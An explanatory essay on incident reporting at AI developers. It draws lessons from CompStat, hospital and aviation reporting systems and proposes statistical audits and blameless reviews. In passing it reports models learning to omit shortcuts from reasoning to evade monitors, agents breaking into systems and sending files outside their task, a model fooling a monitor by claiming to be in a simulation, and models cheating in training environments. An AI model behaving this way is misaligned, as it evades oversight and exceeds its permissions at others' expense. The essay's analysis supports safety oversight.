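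Penalizing a behavior in training makes it less likely. A model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. If it takes a shortcut without mentioning it, it escapes the penalty and may still benefit from an answer that looks correct. Training will therefore tend to make models leave shortcuts out of their reasoning more often. Anyone who measured shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the shortcuts it still took.

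This resembles CompStat's effect on crime figures because the penalty was tied to the record of an event. The model's written reasoning became a less reliable record of its shortcuts, just as a precinct's robbery count can become less reliable.

However, this result is not evidence of how managers behave. The training process automatically adjusted the model, over many attempts, towards whatever behaviour avoided the penalty, and the model did not have to fear for its job or decide whether to break the rules. How many managers would hide incidents depends partly on conscience and fear of exposure, which a training run cannot measure.

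Google's accident matters more directly for detection. OpenAI has said it is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. If training taught a model to stop writing about its misbehavior, such monitoring would catch fewer incidents, and the count would fall even if every manager reported honestly.

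## How can a real fall in incidents be told from a fall in reporting?

An incident count can fall because fewer incidents happened or because people reported fewer of them. It can also fall by chance, which is worth ruling out first because an AI developer's counts are likely to be small.

### How much a count varies by chance

Suppose a team records 12 incidents in one quarter and 6 in the next. If the true rate has not changed, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to happen in either quarter, like a coin toss. The chance that six or fewer would happen in the second quarter is

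$$\frac{\binom{18}{0}+\binom{18}{1}+\dots+\binom{18}{6}}{2^{18}} = \frac{31{,}180}{262{,}144} \approx 0.119$$

If nothing has changed, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, occurs about 24% of the time. This is double the chance of a fall that large, because a rise from 6 to 12 would have been equally surprising.

The split would have to reach 14 to 4 before its probability dropped below 5%. Even if a manager had halved the true incident rate, 18 incidents would split at least that unevenly only about 23% of the time, so two quarters of data usually wouldn't be enough to confirm the improvement.

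Weekly counts are noisier than quarterly ones. Twelve incidents a quarter is slightly less than one a week, and at that rate about 40% of weeks have none and about a quarter have two or more. If the true rate halved, 63% of weeks would have none, so a single week without incidents is weak evidence of any change. Wheeler (2018), in *Testing changes in short run crime patterns*, tells crime analysts to stop using percentage changes. A rise from 16 robberies to 25 is a 56% increase, but by a standard test, a difference that large would arise by chance 16.5% of the time. Wheeler explains in *Poisson designs and Minimum Detectable Effects* that cutting the same data into shorter periods adds no statistical power. Weekly meetings are still useful for finding out what went wrong in each incident, but they don't make a trend measurable any sooner.

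The coin-toss calculation also holds only if incidents are unrelated, and often they aren't. In one case that Anthropic counts as a single incident, a model attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same test. A team that counted runs would have recorded four incidents from one mistake. Clusters like this make the swings in the count larger than the calculation implies.

Two further corrections come from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which borrows methods for tracking disease. One is to divide incidents by some measure of use. If a team's agents run twice as many sessions and the count stays at 12, the rate has halved. The other is to allow for delay, because the latest period nearly always looks better than it was until its remaining incidents are found. Anthropic discovered one January 2026 break-in in August at the earliest, so any chart drawn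 before then left it out. A simple remedy is to allow the same discovery time for every quarter, for example by counting only incidents found within 90 days of happening.

### Why a high count can be a good sign

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 study of drug errors by Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Units whose members thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching had higher rates (a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match), although Edmondson had expected units with better leaders to make fewer errors.

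Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with the errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and 0.31 with errors that chart review also found, which depended less on staff's willingness to speak. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

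With only eight units, the two correlations could differ that much by chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The observer's ranking supports her explanation better because it did not rely on staff survey answers.

A much larger study also gives reason not to treat a low count as a sign of safety. For *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly higher or lower death rates or patient satisfaction. Hospitals reported slightly fewer incidents where staff said that people involved in incidents were punished, and slightly more where reporting was encouraged. Both correlations were weak (−0.18 and 0.26), so most of the variation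 had other causes. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

Public counts of AI incidents have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed incidents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that companies with mature disclosure programs become more visible. But a high count doesn't prove that a team is safe, because a team with honest staff and poor safeguards would also report many incidents.

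### The ratio of minor to severe incidents

The easiest test is to compare the number of minor incidents reported with the number of serious ones, using figures that a company may already have. When people stop reporting, minor incidents usually disappear from the reports first, so the rail regulator was suspicious of Network Rail's low ratio of minor to serious incidents. In the English hospital data, 70.3% of reports described incidents that did no harm and 0.9% described severe harm or death, a ratio of about 78 to 1. A hospital that reported only five harmless incidents for each severe one would be worth a closer look.

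Nobody knows the normal ratio of minor to severe incidents for AI developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted system for tracking near misses involving AI, so a company can only compare its ratio with its own past ratios. Suppose a company recorded 400 minor incidents and 40 severe ones last year, and 200 minor ones this year. If severe incidents also halved, to 20, safety has probably improved, but if there were still 40, staff may have stopped reporting minor ones. A team with ten minor incidents and one severe one can't use this test, because one more severe incident would halve the ratio.

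The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to reporting. Engineers might fix a common but trivial fault, or more capable models might do more damage when they go wrong.

A manager can defeat the test by having staff file many trivial reports or by downgrading severe incidents. Relabelling ten of the 40 severe incidents as minor would change the figures from 400 minor and 40 severe to 410 and 30, which looks healthier. To catch this, the company needs to log near misses as well as incidents, the first severity grade given to each, and every later change with the name of the person who made it.

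### Bunching just below a threshold

If managers get in trouble for incidents above a certain threshold, some incidents will tend to be recorded just below it. An investigator could plot the recorded values of stolen goods in New York and look for a cluster just under $1,000, the point below which a theft no longer counts as an index crime.

An AI developer might score the severity of incidents from 1 to 10 and send every incident scored 7 or higher to its executives. Suppose a year's records contain 24 incidents scored 5, 28 scored 6, 3 scored 7 and 10 scored 8. If the counts declined smoothly as severity rose, we would expect about 18 incidents scored 6 and 13 scored 7. It looks as though somebody downgraded about ten incidents from 7 to 6.

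A pile just below the line may have an innocent explanation. Shops sell plenty of laptops for $999, and whoever wrote the severity scale may have put the line at a natural gap. The company can test this by moving the line. If executives start reviewing everything from 6 upwards and the pile moves to 5, people are responding to the line. The company can also look for the same pile in teams whose managers aren't judged by the count, much as Eckhouse compared unfounded rape reports with unfounded murders and car thefts.

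Some thresholds separate categories, so an investigator has no numbers to plot. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that CompStat there counted an aggravated domestic battery if the attacker used a firearm, but not if the attacker used another weapon. In such cases an investigator can only check whether the uncounted category grows while the counted one shrinks.

A manager who knows about this test can avoid a cluster of scores at 6 by scoring a 7 as a 4. If the score depends on how many files an agent opened, the manager can also split one incident into several smaller ones. The company should automatically log the facts behind each score, such as the files opened, the systems reached and the time the agent spent outside its task. An auditor can then recalculate the score and merge split incidents.

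### A record the manager does not control

Both of those tests rely on the company's own incident records. A stronger test takes events from a separate record and checks whether the company recorded them too. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took cases of harm to Medicare patients that an earlier federal review had identified and asked the hospitals whether they had recorded them. Of the 266 events for which hospitals responded, 49% were missing from their systems, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

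Many harmful events were missing from hospitals' records because staff did not consider them harm or because the hospital defined harm narrowly, so a large gap does not prove that staff were afraid to report. In 2012, 86% of harm went unrecorded, TechTarget reports. If hospitals went from recording 14% of harm to 51%, their counts would more than triple, even if no more patients were hurt.

AI developers could use complaints from other companies, cloud providers' network records or alerts from a monitoring system that another team runs. If neither list is complete, comparing them can also give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Suppose staff report 40 incidents, automatic monitors log 30, and 12 appear in both. The monitors caught 12 of the 40 that staff reported, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, then the 30 they logged are 30% of the total:

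$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are on neither.

Now suppose that staff reports fall by half.

| | First quarter | Later, if only reporting halved | Later, if incidents halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Logged by monitors | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| In both | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 50 |
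| Share that staff reported | 40% | 20% | 40% |

A manager who showed only the staff reports could show the same drop whether there were fewer incidents or staff were reporting fewer of them. Comparing the reports with the monitors' list shows which happened, provided that nobody has changed the monitors' sensitivity.

The estimate is rough because so few incidents appear in both lists. If nine incidents had appeared in both in the first quarter instead of 12, the estimate would have been 133, and with 16 it would have been 75.

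Researchers have used this method on deaths that officials had a reason to record vaguely. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared death certificates with The Guardian's list of people killed by American police in 2015, which the newspaper compiled from news reports. They found 487 deaths in both, 599 only in the newspaper's list and 36 only in the official figures, and estimated that both had missed another 44. The official figures included about 45% of the total.

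The method can also compare groups. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated that the rate of under-reporting was 50% higher among people in insecure jobs. An AI developer could similarly compare under-reporting in teams whose managers are judged by incident counts and teams whose managers aren't.

### When the two lists are not independent

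The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. If staff mostly report incidents because a monitor has alerted them, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 24 incidents on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would be 50. If staff don't bother to report what a monitor has already flagged, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With six on both, it would be 200.

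Estimating a total from the overlap between two lists of killings usually gives too low a number, according to Lum and Ball (2015) in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, because a killing that attracted attention is likely to be on both lists and an obscure one on neither. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two lists to estimate that American police killed 7,427 people over eight years. Lum and Ball measured how strongly similar lists overlapped in five other countries, applied that to the American figures and arrived at about 10,000.

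The same problem could make this test fail when an AI developer most needs it. Suppose 50 of the 100 incidents are obvious and 50 are subtle. Staff report 30 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, while monitors log 25 and 5. If the lists are otherwise independent, they will share about 15 obvious incidents and one subtle one. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 16 = 75, a quarter too low.

If pressure then makes staff stop reporting the subtle incidents, they report 30, the monitors still log 30, and 15 are in both, so the estimate falls to 60. Incidents appear to have fallen by a fifth, although there were still 100.

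The remedy is to estimate each type of incident separately. The estimate for the obvious ones stays at 50, while the subtle ones have no overlap between the lists and so can't be estimated, though the five that only the monitors caught are still a warning. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, nobody can directly test whether two lists are independent. With a third list, such as incidents found by outside auditors, a company could estimate how strongly the other two depend on each other.

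A manager could defeat the comparison by making the monitors less sensitive, so that both lists shrink as they would after a real improvement. Mistaking records of two different events for records of the same event would also lower the estimate. The company needs to log every change to the monitors' settings, give each event an identifier that both lists use, and record whether the person who reported an incident had already seen an alert about it.

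### Re-grading a random sample

Re-grading means having somebody else review the evidence and decide again how to classify an event. It takes more work than comparing lists, because people have to read the cases. The Police and Crime Commissioner for Northumbria's *Audit of Crime Recording Standards* (2014) describes how Northumbria Police, in north-east England, checked about 1,800 incidents a month that officers had not recorded as crimes, to see whether each decision was right. Every area had a minimum number of checks, and auditors did more where unusually few incidents were recorded as crimes. The registrar who oversaw the audits was not responsible for the force's performance.

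The force sampled incidents that officers had decided not to count, which a sample of recorded crimes would have missed. The routine audits found that 91% to 94% of decisions followed the rules.

A special audit of about 2,500 incidents in October 2013 put the figure at 88% overall and 82% for theft. Most of the problem with theft involved phones, bags and wallets that went missing on nights out, when officers had to decide whether they had been lost or stolen. The auditors then called some of the victims in doubtful cases. Half of these incidents should have been recorded as crimes and 40% should not, and in the other 10% the victim couldn't tell. This raised the overall estimate to 94%, so the written records had made the force look worse than it was. However, the force was checking its own records, and the national inspectorate's figure for all forces in 2014 was only 81%.

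At an AI developer, the equivalent sample would come from alerts that staff dismissed as false alarms and problems they filed as routine bugs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a reason to check such decisions. Automated monitors flagged some of its training environments as faulty, for example because a model could cheat in them, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings. The flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

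An audit of dismissed alerts needs a large enough sample. If 2% of dismissed alerts were real incidents, an auditor who re-graded 100 of them would have a 13% chance of finding none. The auditor would need to re-grade about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Random sampling doesn't work for rarer events. After its first search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic found that it had missed a batch, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of the four. So besides random samples, a company needs targeted checks, like Northumbria's extra checks in areas with few recorded crimes, and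 a complete list of transcripts to draw from.

A manager can defeat re-grading by writing a misleading summary if the auditor reads only the summary. Waiting until the logs are deleted may also work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many developers keep interaction logs only briefly because of storage costs or privacy policies. The company would need to keep the original logs, including those for alerts that staff dismissed, until auditors have drawn their sample. It would also need to hide the first grade from the person giving the second.

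### Planting test incidents

The most expensive test is to create incidents on purpose and see how many are reported. Its advantage is that the company knows how many incidents it created.

Anthropic similarly checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its past break-ins. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A second set of new monitors, which reads models' written reasoning afterward, would have missed one of the three because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Replaying old incidents tests detection, but it can't show whether a person who sees an incident will report it.

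To test whether reporting has fallen, a company could have a closely supervised agent do something harmless but forbidden, such as opening a dummy file outside its task, where the staff on duty would see it. Suppose the company plants 20 such incidents in a quarter and staff report eight of them, or 40%. If they also report 40 real incidents, the true number is probably about 100. If they report only four of 20 planted incidents and 20 real ones in the next quarter, the estimate is still 100, so reporting has probably fallen.

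A drop from eight to four could easily be luck, though, so the company would have to combine results from several teams or quarters. A drop from 40 out of 100 to 20 out of 100 would be much more convincing. The planted incidents must also be about as easy to notice as real ones. If they are more obvious, staff will report a larger share of them, and the estimate of real incidents will be too low.

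Auditors need testing as well. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed collisions with animals as ordinary crashes, then compared their method's estimate of the missing collisions with the number they had hidden. An AI developer could similarly lower the severity grades on copies of 20 old incidents, slip them into the auditors' sample and count how many the auditors correct.

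A manager can defeat a test that uses planted incidents by finding out when they are coming and telling staff to report everything that week. Few people should know the schedule, and those who do should keep a sealed list of what they planted, when, and who would have seen it, so that they can later remove the planted incidents from the totals.

Staff who know that some incidents are fake may also assume that a real one is a test. The company would have to tell them to stop the agent first and then report the incident, even if they think it is a test.

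## How can an AI developer review incidents often without discouraging reports?

A developer can review incidents every week without discouraging reports if managers gain nothing from a low incident count and someone other than those managers grades the incidents. The evidence for this comes from other industries, mainly aviation, and some of it is weaker than it first looks.

### Judging managers on what they do next

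In the earlier formula, a manager would rather hide an incident than record it, because a 5% chance of a penalty of 10 is an expected penalty of 0.5, while recording it brings a penalty of 1. The company could change that by raising the penalty for hiding above 20 or cutting the penalty for recording below 0.5. Cutting the penalty for recording is safer, because harsher penalties for hiding can backfire when superiors reward clean reports, and a company can't do much worse to a manager than dismiss them.

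Managers would still answer for how quickly they passed an incident on, whether they contained it and whether they fixed the cause. They have far more control over these things than over the incident count. Jack Maple's questions about the eight rapes were partly of this kind, since he wanted to know what the precinct was doing about them.

There is little direct evidence that this increases reporting. Reporting improved after Network Rail stopped deducting league-table points for injuries, but other things had changed too.

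Managers can game this approach too, by promising only easy repairs or by marking a repair as finished when it doesn't work. Engineers have to test the repairs, which takes them away from other work.

### What happened when aviation protected people who report

In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The crash led to America's first reporting system for aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by an official at Denmark's aviation regulator (Christensen, 2007). The ASRS collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, the regulator that can suspend their licences.

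The FAA can't use a report against the person who sent it, except in cases of crimes or accidents, according to the FAA (2021). If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still investigate, but it waives the penalty if the person reported to ASRS and meets certain conditions. NASA lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- The event does not call the person's qualifications into question.
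- The person has not been found guilty of a violation in the previous five years.
- The report reached NASA within 10 days of the event.

This gives a pilot a reason to report a mistake that somebody else may have seen, but it doesn't protect someone who broke a rule on purpose.

By the early 2000s ASRS was receiving about 30,000 reports a year, but we can't tell from that total how many people would have reported without the waiver. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a large increase in controllers' reports after the FAA launched a separate voluntary programme for them. ASRS officials also found these reports more candid and detailed. Controllers could already report to ASRS, so the promise of protection had not been enough by itself.

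In 1997 a freedom of information rule forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen. In August 2001 a new law made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. It became an offence to fail to report an incident or to reveal who had reported one. People who report within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, regulators and other aviation bodies.

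| Reports in Denmark | Year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 |
| Aircraft that came too close together | 15 | 40–50 |

Much of the increase from 15 to 980 reports came from kinds of events that controllers had not previously reported at all. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned aircraft that came too close together, and reports of those events only roughly tripled.

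Reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The rise may have been mostly a recovery from an earlier drop. If such reports had halved after 1996 and stayed at that level, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of their level before the drop.

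It is also hard to say how much immunity contributed. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, and Naviair, its air traffic control company, briefed every controller, hired six investigators and recording specialists, and began telling people what came of their reports.

Cases in which people lost protection help separate these causes. The Danish drop after 1997 is one. In another, reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50% after prosecutors charged three of them over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. The prospect of prosecution seems to have been enough to deter their colleagues from reporting.

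More reports also appear to have helped Denmark reduce the number of private aircraft straying onto runways. The regulator noticed many cases and traced most of them to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It began a safety campaign in late 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign reminded pilots to report them, then fell to 9 by 2006. Pilots and others sent in about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year over the period, so a general decline in reporting does not explain the fall. However, there was no comparison group, and the amount of private flying may have changed.

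An AI developer could copy the protection for prompt reports, but the deadline should run from when somebody notices the incident. A deadline of 10 days after the event would have passed long before Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

A developer should also separate the first notice of an incident from the finished investigation. Danish controllers have 72 hours to report an incident, while Naviair's investigators have up to ten weeks to finish investigating it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and later apologized for completing its own investigation before sharing anything.

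### Blameless reviews

Many software companies hold a blameless review after a serious failure, a practice that Google and Etsy helped to popularize. The engineers involved reconstruct what each person saw, expected and did, and the company agrees not to punish them for honest mistakes. If someone deletes a live database by accident, the engineers ask why it looked the same as the test database and why a single command could delete it. They then agree on repairs and give each one an owner and a deadline.

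Most support for blameless reviews comes from companies' descriptions of their own practice. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, came closer to an evaluation by following an unnamed organization outside the software industry for two years. Of its 1,400 employees, 400 operated a process where mistakes could be dangerous. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually reprimanded or retrained them. About six months into the study, the organization let them report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators.

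The number of reports went up, and they became more detailed and useful. Under the old system, operators had already been quick to confess to errors, because a confession ended the matter before anyone asked harder questions. One admitted to giving a false account of events, which the line manager had encouraged. A developer that punishes mistakes might therefore receive many reports but learn little from them.

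Dekker and Laursen asked operators why they had become more willing to report. The main reason operators gave was that they felt they could make a difference, and the lack of punishment mattered less. In the formula, the new system increased b, the value of the help a report brings. But people may find it easier to tell an interviewer that they want to improve safety than that they used to be afraid.

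The study has clear weaknesses. Dekker and Laursen gave no report counts, had no comparison organization and worked closely with the new safety team. They also did not show that incidents became rarer, and argued that serious incidents in very safe organizations are too infrequent to test this.

Another problem with promising never to blame anyone is that some people knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in his foreword to GAIN's guide that "no-blame" cultures failed to deal with them. He preferred a "just culture", in which everyone agrees beforehand where to draw the line between honest mistakes and unacceptable behavior. By his estimate, aviation organizations judged only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

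Whether people report incidents depends partly on which conduct can be punished. New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to punish only recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report.

### Near misses and independent grading

A company that adds near misses to a manager's incident total penalizes the teams that report the most warnings. It should count near misses separately and look into any sudden drop in the number reported. GovAI wants governments to make developers report near misses too, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use.

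Companies would need to agree on what a near miss is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent logging in to a forbidden machine without doing damage is a near miss by this definition, but it could be a full incident under the federal definition, which depends on whether the agent broke through its controls.

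Near-miss reports also take work to review. Specialists at the Danish regulator read every report, about 300 a month. If a developer never responds to these reports, it will probably stop receiving them. GAIN suggests publishing how many reports each part of an organization contributes, but warns against turning this into a monthly quota. A manager with a quota would have a reason to file trivial reports.

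The argument for independent grading is based on what happened without it at Dallas–Fort Worth and in Washington's police department. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a standard classification system for AI incidents, which would make it harder to interpret an incident in whatever way is convenient.

Independent graders know less about a team's software than the team does, so they will sometimes misunderstand an incident or take days to grade it. They are also easy to mislead if they see only a summary, as happened to Network Rail's reporting team. They need the original logs and the right to question the engineers.

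### Outside audits and the federal practices

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 sets out ten practices for training and testing advanced agents:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| **Prepare** | Limit what agents can reach; get staff ready to respond |
| **Detect** | Watch for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| **Respond** | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity |
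| **Recover** | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| **Report** | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

Several of the detailed recommendations would make incidents less likely to go unrecorded. They call for companies to run drills, work with independent outside auditors, and set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for reconstructing what the agents did and writing a report afterwards.

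However, none of the ten practices is about how a company judges its managers. A developer could adopt them all and still pay managers bonuses for low incident counts.

Some evidence supports outside audits. English and Welsh police recorded a larger share of reported crimes after repeated inspections that started from the public's calls. AI developers are also beginning to hire auditors. At a December 3 meeting, company leaders and the White House task force set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The agreement behind the deadline is not binding.

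An auditor can check only evidence that still exists, so GovAI wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve. It also wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and somebody would check that they did. But preserving more evidence also gives others more to use against the company.

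### Safe harbours for companies

To address that problem, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, rules that limit the legal consequences of reporting. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $20 million by reporting an incident benefited from reporting only if exposure would cost it more than $100 million. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting by $10 million, that threshold would fall to $50 million.

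*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, combines safe harbours with legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. This resembles the Danish law, which protects people who report and punishes those who don't. The proposal would also use approved auditors to detect misreporting.

The White House has tried both threats and protection. In October 2026 its task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In mid-November it urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, for at least the next 12 months, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of Emergent,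 a software company. Such advice would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

It would not bind European regulators either. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Companies deciding whether to report a borderline incident will notice that OpenAI's report led to an investigation, even though an investigation is not a punishment and the office may have had good reason to want more information.

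### The case for tougher consequences

Critics of these arrangements worry, with some reason, that managers will neglect safety if incidents don't count against them. In Eckhouse's model, an agent who faces no penalty shirks, and Network Rail's league table did get some units to work more safely.

A developer can keep the consequences for managers but base them on measures that hiding an incident can't improve. It could judge a manager by whether agreed repairs work, or by how well the team's safeguards withstand attacks from outside testers. A manager might still do everything the company asks and have many more incidents than colleagues doing similar work, and the company may eventually have to move that manager to another job. Some of the other managers will then conclude that the total matters after all. Independent grading and audits can't prevent that, but they can make it harder for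 those managers to hide or downplay incidents.

Another objection is that immunity can shield negligence. The aviation schemes limit this by excluding deliberate violations and late reports, but ordinary carelessness sometimes goes unpunished. Schemes that offer immunity have to accept this to learn about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. The trade-off is easier to justify for near misses than for events that hurt people, and the American and Danish rules accordingly withhold protection after an accident.

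The objection is more serious when the protection covers a company. A pilot's waiver protects one person from a penalty, whereas a broad shield for an AI developer could leave the victims of a rogue agent without compensation. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a government liability shield for AI companies, telling them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A narrow safe harbour could avoid much of this problem by reducing regulators' fines for companies that report promptly while leaving victims free to sue. But it would encourage less reporting than a broad shield, because companies that disclosed incidents would still face expensive lawsuits.

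CompStat's defenders argue instead for keeping the tough reviews and catching those who cheat. They can point to the fall in the NYPD's audited error rate and to the commanders the department caught and removed.

CompStat's defenders are right that strict auditing is necessary, but the NYPD's audits were better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate manipulation. Managers can also adapt to an audit, as they did at Dallas–Fort Worth. Audits work best when they start from evidence the manager doesn't control and continue after the first good results.

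Nobody has yet compared harsh and mild reviews under equally strict auditing, so it is still unclear whether harsh questioning adds anything to a good audit. Until somebody does, a developer has good reason to choose strict audits and milder reviews, because fear did documented harm at Network Rail and humiliating managers has no proven benefit.

### One weekly review at an imagined developer

Suppose a developer has 12 teams that run AI agents. Every Wednesday, the head of operations chairs an hour-long review. Three team managers attend in rotation, so each comes about once a month. Any other manager whose team had an incident that week also attends, along with the engineers who dealt with it. The head of security attends and can lend staff to a team that needs help. The head of the grading group, who reports to a committee of the board, attends too. An outside auditor may attend any meeting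 without notice.

The screen shows five figures for the whole company, with no ranking of teams:

| Figure | This week | What the chair asks |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 14 | Are any of them new kinds of problem? |
| Median time from noticing an event to reporting it | 9 hours | What held up the slowest report? |
| Repairs past their deadline | 2 of 11 | Does the team need more people? |
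| Dismissed alerts that proved to be incidents on re-grading | 1 of 20 | Why did someone dismiss it? |
| Planted test incidents reported over the past quarter | 14 of 20 | Who saw the other six, and why didn't they report them? |

The total number of incidents is not among the five. The meeting discusses incidents individually, and this week there are two.

In the first, an agent found a password in a file and used it to log in to a second machine outside its task. An engineer noticed the next morning and reported it within an hour. Two graders read the original logs without seeing the manager's proposed score of 4 out of 10, and they scored the incident 6. The manager may argue for the lower score, but the graders decide, and the record keeps both scores.

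The manager explains what happened and how the team shut the agent down. The chair asks whether other teams keep passwords in files, and a second manager admits that hers does. The head of security lends both teams an engineer for a week. The group gives them until the following Friday to remove the passwords, and the graders will test the repair.

Neither manager is in trouble. The company has published a short list of things it can fault a manager for:

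- sitting on an incident or telling someone not to report it
- misleading the graders
- making a monitor less sensitive without approval
- punishing someone for reporting
- neglecting an agreed repair without asking for help
- knowingly running an agent without a required safeguard

The graders found the second incident among the dismissed alerts. In October, an agent had sent files to an outside server. Someone had closed the alert as a routine bug.

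The security team first makes sure the agent can no longer reach the server, and preserves the logs. Lawyers check whether the company must notify a regulator, and the company tells the server's owner what it knows so far. Two investigators from outside the manager's chain of command then find out who closed the alert and why.

If the engineer who closed the incident misunderstood the rules, nobody is punished, and the graders rewrite the confusing instruction. But here the investigators find messages in which the manager told the engineer to call it a bug until after a product launch. The engineer admits this in the first interview and keeps his job. The manager is fired, although the files were harmless and she would have faced no penalty for reporting the incident in October.

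The graders add the incident to the record under its original date. They also re-grade every alert the team dismissed in the three months before the launch, in case she had hidden other incidents.
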